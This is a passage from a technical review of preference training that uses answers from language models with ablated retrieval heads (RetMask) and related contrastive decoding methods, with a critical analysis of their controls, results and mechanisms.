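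These results raise a problem for RetMask's controls. Geng and colleagues built 21 datasets from pairs of Qwen models of different sizes and had GPT-4o grade the answers from 1 to 5. The larger the average gap between chosen and rejected answers, the more the trained model improved, until the gap reached about 0.55. Widening the gap further made little difference. Masking retrieval heads damages a model more than masking the same number of other heads, so RetMask's pairs probably have a wider quality gap than the pairs from controls that mask other heads. RetMask might therefore outperform those controls because its rejected answers are worse, regardless of which heads were masked to produce them.

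The results by task are evidence against this. If the head controls were only a weaker version of RetMask, they should move each task's score in the same direction as RetMask, but by less. Instead, they moved the re-ranking score in the opposite direction with both sets of prompts, and did about as well as RetMask or better on summarisation. A different kind of contrast between the chosen and rejected answers explains this more easily than a bigger gap in quality. Masking more random heads until a judge rated the rejected answers as poor as RetMask's, and then training on those answers, could settle the matter. Ma and Okazaki reported that training was unstable when a 1-billion-parameter Llama model supplied the rejected answers, so making them worse can only help up to a point.

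A positive gap doesn't guarantee improvement. Training Tülu to prefer answers from a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model to those from a 32- or 14-billion-parameter one made Tülu worse. During training, the probabilities it assigned to both the chosen and the rejected answers fell. Geng and colleagues suggest that Tülu was learning to avoid good behaviour, because even the rejected answers were much better than its own.

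### When a weaker teacher helps

Geng and colleagues also prove a result for logistic regression, here a linear classifier whose accuracy depends only on the angle between its weight vector and the correct one. Let $\alpha$ be the cosine of that angle, so that a perfect classifier has $\alpha = 1$. A student with $\alpha_0$ trains on labels from two teachers, preferring those of the better teacher ($\alpha_c$) to those of the worse one ($\alpha_r$). Given enough dimensions and suitable training settings, the student improves if

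$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2) \;>\; \alpha_0\,\langle e_0,\; e_c - e_r\rangle$$

Here every weight vector has length 1, a classifier's error $e$ is the part of its weight vector perpendicular to the correct vector, and angle brackets denote the dot product. The left side is the useful signal from the gap between the teachers. The right side is the harm done if the difference between the teachers' errors points in the same direction as the student's own error. In a high-dimensional space, unrelated errors are almost perpendicular, so the right side is usually close to zero. Most pairs of teachers therefore work, even if both are worse than the student.

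RetMask doesn't fit this reassuring case, because the student is its own better teacher. Setting $\alpha_c = \alpha_0$ and $e_c = e_0$, and assuming that the student is better than chance, turns the condition into

$$\frac{\langle e_0, e_r\rangle}{\lVert e_0\rVert^2} \;>\; \frac{\alpha_r}{\alpha_0}$$

The left side measures how much of the student's error the worse teacher shares, and the right side measures how much of the student's correct part it retains. For training to help, a worse teacher that retains half of the correct part must share more than half of the error. If the worse teacher's errors were unrelated to the student's and it still did better than chance, training would make the student worse.

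So when a model supplies its own chosen answers, the ideal source of rejected answers has the model's faults but lacks its strengths. This favours ablation, because an ablated copy keeps nearly all of the intact model's weights and so probably has more of its faults than a smaller model does. However, the proof uses a linear classifier, which is much simpler than a language model, and a simpler loss than DPO.

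### The quality of the chosen answers

Pan and colleagues find that DPO depends mainly on the quality of the chosen answers, which seems to suggest the opposite. They also started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT and averaged each result over three runs. They scored the answers with a reward model, which let them vary the quality of the chosen answers separately from the gap between chosen and rejected ones.

Improving the chosen answers while keeping the gap between chosen and rejected answers about the same raised the score on the conversation test AlpacaEval 2 by 7.1 to 8.7 points. Widening the gap with exactly the same chosen answers raised it by only 0.8 to 1.4 points. Pan and colleagues also report that a wider gap raised the score by 3.0 to 4.6 points in comparisons that they describe as holding chosen quality constant. But the chosen answers in the wide-gap sets also had better average scores,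 so the estimate of 0.8 to 1.4 points is more trustworthy.

In a further experiment, the chosen answers stayed fixed while the model wrote new rejected answers throughout training. For small $\beta$, this is provably almost the same as supervised training on the chosen answers, because the effects of the model's own samples cancel out on average. The two kinds of training also had similar AlpacaEval 2 scores, with 37.6 and 35.8 for one dataset and 19.0 and 18.7 for another.

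RetMask reverses this arrangement by using the model's own samples as the chosen answers, so the theorem doesn't imply that ablated answers are useless. The measured effects also conflict less than they first appear to. Changing only the rejected answers moved AlpacaEval 2 scores by about a point in Pan and colleagues' cleanest comparisons. It moved HELMET scores at 128K by 1.15 to 1.64 points when RetMask replaced one of its three weaker-source controls, though the scales differ and the two results are only loosely comparable. The main difference is that Pan and colleagues' model could also imitate answers better than its own, which RetMask rules out.

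The results for the judged pairs are harder to reconcile with their conclusion. In that control, the chosen answer is the better of the model's own samples, so its average quality should be at least as high as in RetMask, yet training on these pairs gave the worst results on long texts. A judge of short chat answers may reward qualities that matter in conversation, which Pan and colleagues measured but HELMET mostly doesn't test. Ma and Okazaki report no conversation scores for the judged pairs, so this is a guess.

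Geng and colleagues disagree with Pan and colleagues more directly, because they trained the same Tülu model and found that improving the chosen answers stops helping much once they are as good as the model's own. GPT-4o rated the chosen answers from their 3-billion-parameter Qwen model at 3.98 out of 5 and those in the official Tülu data at 4.44. Training on the Qwen pairs nevertheless gave a higher AlpacaEval 2 score, 36.1 compared with 32.8.

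Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of test. In Pan and colleagues' comparisons with equal gaps, higher-quality chosen answers added as much as 8.7 points on AlpacaEval 2 but only 0.7 to 3.1 on tests of school mathematics, knowledge and instruction following. Geng and colleagues average results over eleven benchmarks, which dilutes any effect on conversation.

Geng and colleagues' account suggests that the intact model's answers are good enough to serve as RetMask's chosen answers, and that effort should go into the contrast with the ablated copy's answers. Pan and colleagues would expect larger gains from using a stronger model's answers as the chosen ones. Keeping the ablated copy's answers and replacing only the chosen ones would test this on long texts, but any gain would combine the effect of imitating the stronger model with the effect of the heads missing from the ablated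 copy.

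## The same contrast in other tasks and forms of training

RHIO comes close to testing stronger chosen answers because its faithful answers come from a much larger model, but it uses a handful of retrieved documents instead of long texts. The errors in its unfaithful answers can be small. In one example from Huang and colleagues, the documents give Lake Kariba's storage capacity as 185 cubic kilometres, and the unfaithful answer gives about 180.

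### Training on both kinds of answer

DPO lowers the probability of the rejected answers. RHIO instead trains the model to write them on request. Huang and colleagues introduce two control tokens, a positive one that goes with every faithful answer and a negative one that goes with every unfaithful answer. The loss has one term for each:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log p_\theta(y^+ \mid t^+, x, c)\big] \;-\; \mathbb{E}\big[\log p_\theta(y^- \mid t^-, x, c)\big]$$

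Here $x$ is the question, $c$ the documents, $y^+$ and $y^-$ the faithful and unfaithful answers, and $t^+$ and $t^-$ the control tokens. Both terms are ordinary supervised training, and neither compares the two answers. A perfectly flexible model with unlimited data would learn two separate distributions, so training on unfaithful answers would not change its answers after the positive token. Any benefit from the second term must therefore come from the parameters that both kinds of answer share.

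The comparison comes later, when the model generates text. It makes two predictions for each next token, one under each control token, and combines them:

$$\text{next-token probabilities} = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{(1+\alpha)\,\ell^+ - \alpha\,\ell^-}{\tau}\right)$$

The logits $\ell^+$ and $\ell^-$ are the model's raw scores for each token, which the softmax function turns into probabilities. Huang and colleagues set the temperature $\tau$ to 1 and $\alpha$ to 0.2. Suppose the model is about to write Lake Kariba's capacity. Under the positive token it gives "185" a probability of 0.6 and "180" a probability of 0.4, and under the negative token it gives them 0.3 and 0.7. The subtraction raises the probability of "185" from 0.60 to 0.66. This is contrastive decoding with one model as both expert and amateur, so the masked copy is not needed after training.

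### Faithfulness and answer quality

Huang and colleagues tested RHIO on GroundBench, a collection of 2,913 questions they assembled from five existing datasets. They made sure the documents supplied with each question contain enough information to answer it. MiniCheck again scored the answers for faithfulness. The table shows the average score over the five datasets, in per cent.

| Training of Llama 2 | 7B | 13B |
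|---|---|---|
| Supervised, faithful answers only | 72.98 | 74.40 |
| The same, followed by DPO | 76.83 | 79.79 |
| RHIO without the subtraction | 80.03 | 80.42 |
| RHIO | 82.35 | 83.77 |

RHIO improves on supervised training by 9.4 points at both sizes. The paper's figures of 12.84% and 12.59% are relative increases. Training on both kinds of answer contributes 6 to 7 points, and the subtraction adds another 2 to 3. Huang and colleagues tried five values of $\alpha$ on GroundBench, and $\alpha = 0.2$ gave the best result, so the subtraction's contribution may be slightly inflated.

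Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which wrote the faithful training answers, scored 75.87 on GroundBench. The RHIO models are therefore more faithful than the model they imitate, even without the subtraction. Supervised training alone did not achieve this. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o, when prompted, scored 82.33, tying with the 7-billion-parameter RHIO model. GPT-4o was more faithful than RHIO on three of the five datasets and less faithful on the other two.

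The unfaithful answers double the size of the training set, so RHIO makes about twice as many updates as the supervised run. The extra updates probably explain little of the gain, because the answers with swapped names also doubled the set and hardly helped. The model also can't just be learning to tell Llama 3.1's style from Llama 2's, because the answers that a Llama 2 chat model was instructed to write had the same difference in style and helped much less. However, RHIO has no random-head control in training.

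A model can also score higher on faithfulness by leaving things out, because MiniCheck only checks the sentences in the answer. The next table shows how well the answers match reference answers. For the first three datasets, the measure is word overlap. For ELI5-WebGPT, it is the share of the reference answer's claims that the model's answer covers, and for QuoteSum, it is a combination of fluency and accurate quotation.

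| Dataset | Supervised 7B | RHIO 7B | Supervised 13B | RHIO 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLAPNQ | 37.43 | 38.71 | 37.18 | 41.14 |
| ExpertQA | 42.47 | 39.34 | 42.85 | 39.65 |
| HAGRID | 50.89 | 49.59 | 53.88 | 50.64 |
| ELI5-WebGPT | 47.85 | 42.07 | 47.72 | 42.84 |
| QuoteSum | 40.81 | 42.81 | 40.64 | 42.82 |

Quality fell on three datasets and rose on two, with the same pattern at both model sizes. The largest loss was in coverage on ELI5-WebGPT, where GPT-4o scored 59.04. In the larger model, the subtraction caused this loss, since the model covered 48.13% of the claims without the subtraction. In the smaller model, the training caused most of the loss.

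Human raters judged the answers more favorably. Two annotators examined 200 answers from four systems, about 50 each. They found 87.5% of statements fully supported in the answers of the 13-billion-parameter RHIO model, 86.5% in GPT-4o's and 76.8% in the supervised model's. They also rated completeness on a five-point scale, giving RHIO 3.8, GPT-4o 4.2 and the supervised model 3.2. RHIO's one-percentage-point lead over GPT-4o in faithfulness means little with so few answers, but the raters saw no sign that RHIO made answers less complete than supervised training did.

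One published answer suggests that RHIO gets its high scores by keeping close to the wording of the documents. When asked how Russian Blue and British Blue cats differ, the trained model describes the Russian Blue's eyes, paws and fur almost word for word as one of the documents does. The answer is faithful but barely compares the two breeds.

RHIO also improved Mistral-7B-v0.3, raising its average from 58.8 with supervised training to 79.2. Mistral gained more than Llama 2 mostly because it started much lower, since their final scores are similar.

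### DPO on the same kind of data

The DPO row in the first table shows the RHIO experiment closest to RetMask. Huang and colleagues trained the supervised models for two more epochs (passes through the data), with masked answers as the rejected ones. The two models' averages rose by 3.9 and 5.4 points. Scores improved in nine of the ten combinations of model and dataset, but the smaller model's score on CLAPNQ fell from 82.46 to 82.13.

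Even before the subtraction, control tokens beat DPO by 3.2 points at 7 billion parameters and 0.6 at 13 billion. This is weak evidence against DPO, because the DPO run used a learning rate 40 times lower and Huang and colleagues describe only one setting. They also didn't run DPO with rejected answers from any other source, so the trial shows that masked answers can serve as rejected ones in a task with documents, but not that they are better than the alternatives.

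### Visual retrieval heads

Park and colleagues followed RetMask's method much more closely, in models that locate objects in pictures. They made 6,000 pairs of boxes from the training sets of the RefCOCO, RefCOCO+ and RefCOCOg benchmarks, masking the top 20 visual retrieval heads to produce the rejected boxes. They then trained the intact model on these pairs with DPO for four epochs at a learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-7}$. For the control run, they masked 20 random heads outside the first layer, choosing new ones for each example.

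The models in Park and colleagues' masking experiments began with average accuracies of about 82% to 90% on the three benchmarks, so the average gain of 0.78 percentage points would remove between 4% and 8% of the errors. They call the gains modest but consistent and report that the random-head control improved less.

The choice of test examples is unlikely to explain the 0.78-point gain. If Park and colleagues used the same 8,811, 3,804 and 7,573 examples as in their masking experiments, one model's average accuracy has a standard error of about 0.3 points. For two models with unrelated mistakes, the difference would have a standard error of about 0.4 points, roughly half the gain. The actual standard error is smaller because the trained and untrained models answer the same questions and mostly fail on the same ones. Park and colleagues report no repeated training runs, so their results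 don't show how much the gain would vary between runs.

Masking 20 random heads hardly changes a model's accuracy on these benchmarks, so many control pairs must contain two nearly identical boxes. If the two answers in a pair are identical, their terms in the DPO loss cancel and the model learns nothing from the pair. The control can therefore show that the rejected boxes have to be wrong, but not that masking visual retrieval heads is a particularly good way to make them wrong. A simple way to test that would be to move correct boxes to random places in the picture and use them as the rejected answers.

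Park and colleagues trained on the model's own boxes, some of which were wrong, although the datasets contain the correct ones. Using the correct box as the chosen answer would be simpler and would remove the mislabelled pairs. They also trained and tested on the same task, so their experiment can't show whether the benefit carries over to different inputs, as RetMask's seems to carry over from short chats to long documents.

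The experiment adds evidence that the recipe doesn't depend on text retrieval heads. Masking the heads that the text-based needle test selects did much less harm to object location than masking visual retrieval heads, so developers have to find the right heads for each task. That is easy in this case, because five to ten annotated pictures identify nearly the same top 20 heads as 200 do. Models built on the same language model also share many of these heads, even if they process images differently. Park and colleagues found the heads in Magma-8B, then masked the heads at the same positions in LLaVA-NeXT-Llama3-8B, whose accuracy fell from 85.8% to 5.8%. Developers could therefore probably reuse a list of heads to make an ablated copy of a related model.

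### Contrast without training

DeCoRe skips training altogether. Gema and colleagues run the intact model and the masked copy side by side and combine their predictions for every token with the same formula as RHIO. The masked copy takes the place of the negative control token, and the weight $\alpha$ changes from one token to the next. They set it to the entropy of the intact model's prediction, a measure of how undecided the model is:

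$$\alpha = -\sum_{v} p(v)\,\log p(v)$$

where $p(v)$ is the probability that the intact model gives to token $v$. If the model is certain of the next token, $\alpha$ is zero and the masked copy has no influence. If it is torn between two equally likely tokens, $\alpha$ is 0.69, and with ten equally likely tokens it is 2.3.

Gema and colleagues also tested context-aware decoding, which allows a direct comparison between a damaged model and a damaged input. The scores below are for Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

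| Test | Ordinary decoding | Subtracting the model without documents | Subtracting the masked model (DeCoRe) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual consistency of news summaries (XSum) | 47.61 | 67.16 | 66.10 |
| Questions with a supporting document (NQ-Open) | 69.68 | 69.83 | 70.66 |
| Questions with a substituted answer (NQ-Swap) | 60.62 | 74.21 | 66.08 |
| Multi-step questions with documents (MuSiQue) | 69.84 | 73.02 | 74.47 |
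| Instructions that conflict with a memorised phrase (MemoTrap) | 65.86 | – | 74.14 |
| Checkable instructions (IFEval) | 70.24 | – | 68.39 |

Removing the documents works far better than using the masked copy on NQ-Swap. That makes sense, because the mistake to avoid there is answering from memory, and a model without the document can only answer from memory. The masked copy is slightly better on multi-step questions, where the model writes out its reasoning and has to copy from it. DeCoRe also works without documents, although it made Llama-3-8B slightly worse at following checkable instructions. Scores on trivia questions without documents hardly changed.

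The MemoTrap result is hard to explain as a retrieval effect. DeCoRe relies on the masked copy making more of the relevant errors than the intact model, but Llama-3-8B scored higher on MemoTrap with 60 retrieval heads masked (68.49) than it did intact. With 100 random heads masked, it averaged 74.65, about as high as with DeCoRe. Almost any kind of damage seems to make the model less likely to repeat a memorised phrase, so MemoTrap scores are little help in explaining why the contrast works.

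Tests with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model provide a decoding counterpart to RetMask's smaller-model control.

| Prediction subtracted from Llama-3-70B's | XSum | MemoTrap | IFEval | NQ-Swap | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.32 | 68.47 | 77.45 | 76.11 | 49.57 |
| Llama-3-8B's | 54.73 | 69.27 | 71.72 | 68.37 | 57.77 |
| Its own masked copy's | 65.49 | 74.07 | 78.56 | 79.79 | 53.98 |

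Subtracting the smaller model's prediction made the large model worse on three of these tests, whereas subtracting the masked copy's improved all five. The smaller model gave the better score only on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions, perhaps because the smaller model repeats more of them. The two methods also weight the subtraction differently, but that doesn't fully explain the gap. When Gema and colleagues used DeCoRe's entropy rule with a smaller model in place of the masked copy, the IFEval score fell even further, to 61.37. This supports the idea that an ablated copy gives a cleaner contrast than a smaller model.

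The best number of heads to mask depends on the task. As Gema and colleagues masked more heads, up to 100, DeCoRe tended to do better on summaries and MemoTrap and worse on IFEval and questions about a document. A decoding method can use a different number for each task, while RetMask requires choosing one before training. Gema and colleagues also ran an experiment with random heads and take the results as further support for choosing retrieval heads.

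### Heads chosen for a user's style

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Heads in Large Language Models*, apply the same subtraction to personalised writing. The model sees examples of a user's past texts and has to write, say, a headline as that user would. To find the relevant heads, they mask one head at a time and measure how much worse the model predicts what the user really wrote:

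$$\text{score}(h) = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(\text{model without } h) - \mathcal{L}(\text{model})\big]$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the average negative log-probability of each token in the user's text. The heads with the highest scores are the preference heads. This procedure needs no needle test and no assumption about where a head should attend, so developers could use it for any behaviour that they have examples of.

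However, a head that the model needs for writing any text will also get a high score. Subtracting the same measurement for other people's texts would correct for this. Zhang and colleagues find that the top heads of different users hardly overlap, and they conclude that personalisation works through different heads for different people. Noisy scores would also produce little overlap. Identifying one user's top heads twice, from two halves of that user's texts, would show which explanation is right.

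Their results are mixed. They compare their method, which subtracts the prediction of a model without preference heads, with DeCoRe and two other contrastive methods, using three models on LaMP, a benchmark for personalised writing and prediction. For news headlines, their method was the best or second-best by word overlap. For titles of scholarly papers, it was the worst of the four with every model. They claim the lowest error in predicting product ratings, but in the published scores another method has a lower error with both models tested. The tables omit ordinary decoding, so they don't show whether the method improves on it. Human judges preferred the method's headlines to those of context-aware decoding in 40 of 100 cases and the reverse in 34, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

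Zhang and colleagues ran two controls, one that masks the same number of randomly chosen heads and one that uses random masking patterns. They write that random heads consistently lowered performance and that random patterns gave unstable results, but the evidence they print is a set of maps showing where the selected heads lie. Randomly chosen heads will look scattered on such a map whatever their effect on performance, so without scores the controls establish little.

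Their estimate of the added computation helps weigh decoding against training. For Llama-3-8B with 32 generated tokens, the second prediction adds only 2% to 6%, because most of the computation goes into reading the prompt. On the same figures, a 500-token answer to a 512-token prompt would take about 50% more computation. The estimate also assumes that both predictions share one reading of the prompt. The preference heads would then still be active during that reading, so the second prediction wouldn't quite come from the masked model in their formula.

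### Layers, steering and retraining

Developers can also get a weaker prediction by switching off layers instead of attention heads. DoLa, by Chuang and colleagues (2023), reads a prediction from an earlier layer, which amounts to ablating every later layer, and subtracts it from the final prediction. Autocontrastive decoding, by Gera and colleagues (2023), also contrasts early and late layers. In Gema and colleagues' tests of faithfulness and instruction following, DoLa changed Llama-3-8B's scores by only about a point in either direction, far less than DeCoRe did.

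A developer can also shift a head's output in a chosen direction instead of removing it. Inference-time intervention uses simple classifiers, trained on TruthfulQA data, to find heads and directions associated with true statements, and shifts the model's activations along those directions. This raised Llama-3-8B's TruthfulQA score from 39.41 to 43.70, but lowered its NQ-Swap score from 60.62 to 51.08 and its IFEval score from 70.24 to 52.31. A developer could reverse the direction to produce false answers and use them as the rejected ones. Given these side effects, those answers might differ from the intact model's in much more than truthfulness, at least in a model of this size.

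Induce-then-contrast decoding changes a copy of the model's weights by fine-tuning it on automatically generated false statements, then subtracts the copy's predictions from the original model's. Gema and colleagues point out that this needs an extra round of training and depends on the quality of the false statements.

These are all decoding methods, and using them to write rejected answers would demand more of the weakened model. During contrastive decoding, the weakened model only predicts the next token of text the combined system is writing, so its mistakes don't accumulate. To supply a rejected answer for DPO, it has to write hundreds of tokens by itself, and each mistake stays in the context for its later predictions. A prediction from a middle layer may be good enough to subtract but too poor to produce a readable paragraph. Before training on such answers, developers would need to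 find a setting at which the weakened model still writes fluently, as Ma and Okazaki did for the number of masked heads.

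## What changes inside the trained model

RetMask could improve scores on long texts without strengthening the retrieval heads, so Ma and Okazaki checked the heads directly by rerunning the needle test after training. For two models, they compared each head's retrieval score (the share of the needle it copies) with its score before training.

### Retrieval scores before and after

In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the average score over all heads rose from 0.017 to 0.020. The 40 heads that Ma and Okazaki had ablated to produce the rejected answers gained 0.051 on average, and the other 984 gained 0.001. The total gain was therefore 2.04 for the ablated heads and 0.98 for the rest, so the ablated heads, which are 3.9% of all heads, account for about two thirds of the rise. The published figures are rounded, so that share could be anywhere from 58% to 81%.

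Qwen3-8B changed much less, from 0.020 to 0.021. Because these figures are rounded, the actual rise could be anywhere from almost zero to 0.002. Ma and Okazaki give no separate figure for the model's 79 ablated heads, but even if the entire rise of 0.001 came from those heads, they would have gained only about 0.015 each on average. The needle test also ran with Qwen3's reasoning turned off, although the model reasoned in its training answers and on HELMET, so the test could miss changes that matter only when the model reasons.

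Ma and Okazaki conclude that RetMask selectively strengthens the heads it targets. As this would predict, Llama gained more than Qwen3 both in retrieval scores and on long texts, but the comparison covers only two models.

### Other explanations for the rise

Training might instead have raised every head's score by the same proportion, 17.6%. The highest-scoring heads, which are by definition the ones RetMask ablates, would then gain the most. For a 17.6% rise to produce a gain of 0.051, the 40 heads would need an average score of about 0.29 before training. The paper doesn't give their average, but it must be between 0.1, the threshold, and 0.44, the value if every other head scored zero. That range includes 0.29, so the ablated heads may have gained the most only because they started highest.

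A change in how the model words its answers could cause such a rise, because a head gets credit only for needle tokens that the model writes. Suppose a head always attends to the right token in a 10-token needle. If the model writes six of the tokens and paraphrases the rest, the head scores 0.6. If training then teaches the model to quote nine, the score rises to 0.9 even though the head hasn't changed. RetMask's pairs could well teach fuller quotation, since some rejected answers drop parts of names and addresses.

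Using the same test to choose the heads and measure the change adds to the problem, because the result can't show whether the heads got better at anything except copying a planted sentence. Random error is a less likely explanation, because it should have lowered the ablated heads' scores. A head chosen because of a lucky first score would tend to score lower on the second test.

The most serious gap is the lack of a control, because Ma and Okazaki report no retrieval scores for the models trained on answers from the random-head copy or from a smaller model. Those runs also improved Llama on long texts, though by less than half as much. If their retrieval heads' scores also rose by about 0.05, the rise would be a general effect of this kind of training.

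### Measurements that could settle it

One test is to ablate the same 40 heads in both the original and the trained model. If RetMask works by strengthening these heads, the trained model should lose most of its lead on HELMET. If it keeps the lead, the improvement comes from something else. Ablating all 40 might lower both models' scores so much that any lead would disappear, so it would be safer to ablate a few at a time.

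Researchers could also copy the trained weights of just those heads into the original model and measure how much of the improvement this reproduces. This would detect a case that repeated ablation can't, in which later layers have learned to make better use of the heads' output. Ablating the heads would then remove the improvement, but copying them wouldn't reproduce it.

Researchers could separate better attention from fuller quotation by giving both models the same prompt and the same correct answer, then recording where each head attends at every token. Differences in how the models word their own answers would then not affect the comparison.

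### What DPO changes in other models

An experiment on toxic language shows why these tests matter. Lee and colleagues (2024) had suggested that DPO makes a model less toxic by reducing the activity of a few "toxic" neurons in the MLP layers, which alternate with the attention layers in a transformer. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) trained four models with DPO on 24,576 pairs of toxic and non-toxic texts. They then set the toxic neurons in each original model to their average activity after DPO and changed nothing else.

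In Llama-3.1-8B, DPO lowered the average toxicity score from 0.496 to 0.241. Changing only the 256 neurons most closely aligned with toxicity lowered it to 0.488, about 3% of the full effect. Across the four models, these neurons accounted for 2.5% to 24% of the effect. Most of it came from small shifts throughout the MLP layers. Roughly half of all neurons shifted towards toxicity and the rest away from it, but overall toxicity fell. When Yang and colleagues gave the neurons that had shifted away from toxicity the activity they had after training, Llama's score fell to 0.278, about 85% of the full effect.

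The retrieval heads could be like the toxic neurons, which changed in the expected direction but explained little of the improvement. The comparison is loose, because Yang and colleagues studied neurons, not attention heads, and their toxic texts didn't come from a model with particular neurons switched off. Training on pairs made by ablating a component may well have a more local effect.

Sasaki and Sato (2026), in *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, give some reason to expect local effects. They start from Mukherjee and colleagues' finding (2025) that alignment training of this kind leaves most of a model's parameters almost unchanged. To explain it, they examine the direction in which a single pair pushes the parameters at the start of training:

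$$\Phi = \beta\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

Each gradient $\nabla_\theta$ lists how the log-probability of an answer responds to a small change in each parameter. When the two answers share tokens, those tokens' contributions cancel, leaving mainly the parameters that distinguish the answers. In models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters, including Llama-3-8B-Instruct, more than 90% of the entries in $\Phi$ were close to zero.

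With RetMask, the remaining entries might include the weights of the retrieval heads. But the cancellation is exact only until the two answers diverge, because after that even a word that appears in both answers follows different text. RetMask samples its answers separately, and in the Chengdu example they differ from the first word. Sasaki and Sato used ordinary preference data, so their result doesn't show how an ablated model's answers affect the parameters. A direct check would be to compare how much the weights of the ablated heads and the other heads changed during RetMask training.

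Changing a few weights in an early layer can shift the activity of neurons in every later layer, so the findings about toxicity and sparse updates are compatible.

### Do models with fewer retrieval heads gain more?

Ma and Okazaki also use retrieval scores to explain why some models respond better to RetMask. In Llama, a few heads do most of the copying, so ablating them makes the rejected answers much worse than the chosen ones. In Qwen3 and Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, copying is spread across more heads. The remaining heads can compensate for the ablated ones, which leaves less contrast to learn from. Ma and Okazaki suggest that developers could use the distribution of scores to predict whether RetMask is worth trying.

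The current results include new Olmo-3 runs that correct an implementation error. These runs show a gain at every length, including for Olmo-3-7B-Think, which had barely changed in the earlier results. The table averages HELMET gains over the four lengths that all the models can handle, 8K to 64K.

| Model | Gain in points | Gain as a share of the starting score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.9 | 3.5% |
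| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | 1.3 | 3.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.7 | 1.4% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 0.4 | 0.9% |

Ma and Okazaki say that gains correlate with concentration, but they plot the scores without giving a correlation coefficient or a measure of each model's concentration. They also say that the plot for Olmo-3-Think isn't directly comparable with the others, because that model writes out its reasoning before it answers the needle question. That leaves three models with one training run each, and two unrelated rankings of three models match exactly one time in six. The ranking by gain is also uncertain, since Olmo-3-Instruct ties with Llama when the gain is measured relative to the starting score.

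The two Olmo models are a further difficulty because the Instruct model gained about three times as much as the other. They share the same pretraining, and Wu and colleagues found that later training changes retrieval scores little. Ma and Okazaki suggest that the needle test may identify heads less accurately in a model that reasons before answering. If so, the choice of heads can matter as much as how concentrated they are.

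Lin and colleagues provide an independent check for two of the models. In their needle tests, 23% of Llama's heads copied a needle token at some point, compared with 36% of Qwen3's. They also measured how evenly the heads shared the copying, using entropy. Llama's entropy was 3.82, equivalent to 45 equally active heads, and Qwen3's was 4.10, equivalent to 61. Retrieval therefore seems more concentrated in Llama, but RetMask ablated nearly twice as many heads in Qwen3, which should offset at least some of the difference.

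### Heads that change from token to token

RetMask ablates a fixed list of heads, whereas Lin and colleagues find that the heads that copy text change from token to token. In Llama, the sets active at two successive tokens have a Jaccard similarity of only 0.28. Masking the active heads at each token lowered needle-in-a-haystack accuracy far more than masking the same number of heads from the top of a fixed ranking. The pattern was similar on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. For that test they scored heads by their attention to the supporting facts, so the result doesn't depend on literal copying.

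These comparisons masked about 13 heads in Llama, but RetMask masks 40. Lin and colleagues argue that longer lists still miss most of the active heads, because the Jaccard similarity falls from 0.35 for the top 20 heads to 0.21 for the top 50 and 0.12 for the top 100. But Jaccard similarity divides the overlap by the size of the two sets combined, so it can fall just because the list gets longer. The average number of active heads makes it possible to estimate how many of them each list includes.

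| Model | Active heads in the top 20 | In the top 50 | In the top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66% | 84% | 96% |
| Qwen3-8B | 63% | 80% | 91% |

These estimates are rough because they treat every token as average. They suggest that RetMask's lists cover about four fifths of the heads copying at a typical token in Llama and slightly more in Qwen3. So the changing set of heads is a smaller problem for RetMask than it first appears. The estimates are also evidence against the concentration explanation, because ablation seems to remove as large a share of the active heads in Qwen3 as in Llama.

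Other heads take over part of the copying after an ablation, but this may not help much. When Lin and colleagues masked 20 active heads in Llama, accuracy still fell from 100% to zero. However, their test is strict because the needle contains a random identifier, and one wrong character counts as failure.

### Heads that retrieve without copying

The needle test may also miss some of the heads that matter. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (Gema, Alex and Minervini, 2026) gives an example in which a head attends to the words "Eiffel Tower" but pushes the model towards the answer "Yuki", a person connected with the tower in the text. The usual retrieval score doesn't count this head, because the model doesn't write the words the head attends to.

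Their method, LOCOS, measures what a head adds to the output. For head $h$ and position $j$ in the text, it computes

$$\phi_{h,j} = \alpha_{h,j}\; u_y^{\top}\, W_o^{h}\, v_{h,j}$$

where $\alpha_{h,j}$ is the attention weight, $v_{h,j}$ is the vector that the head reads at that position, and $W_o^h$ is its output projection. The vector $u_y$ is the direction that makes the correct token $y$ more likely. LOCOS adds up these contributions over the needle and subtracts the average contribution of an equally long stretch of the remaining text.

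Gema and colleagues tested the method on NoLiMa, a needle test whose answers require understanding the needle instead of copying from it. They disabled each head by replacing the signal that directs its attention with an average one. Qwen3-8B's score for overlap with the correct answers fell from 0.401 to 0.292 without the top 50 heads from the ordinary needle test, and to zero without the top 50 from LOCOS. Simple arithmetic and factual recall stayed near their original level. On MuSiQue's multi-step questions, which were not used to choose the heads, disabling the LOCOS heads reduced accuracy from 55% to 8%.

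So Qwen3 may rely on a small group of retrieval heads after all, and the ordinary needle test may miss many of them. Similarly, disabling 50 LOCOS heads brought the NoLiMa score of OLMo-3.1-32B close to zero, although other research describes retrieval in OLMo models as widely spread. OLMo-3.1-32B is much larger than the models in the RetMask experiments, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Across six models and two long-text benchmarks, disabling the heads LOCOS picks did the most damage in only six of the twelve combinations. On MuSiQue, disabling the ordinary retrieval heads did more damage in both Gemma-3 models and in OLMo-3.1. A different method of finding important heads agreed with LOCOS on only two of the top ten in Qwen3-8B, so the heads LOCOS picks are more trustworthy as a group than individually.

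Gema and colleagues propose masking LOCOS heads to get a stronger contrast in methods such as RetMask, but leave this to future work. Qwen3 would be a good model to try it on because it gained little from RetMask. If training on rejected answers from a copy with LOCOS heads masked improved Qwen3 much more, the small gain from RetMask would probably be due to ablating the wrong heads rather than to Qwen3's retrieval being spread over too many heads.

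## Risks of learning from an ablated model's answers

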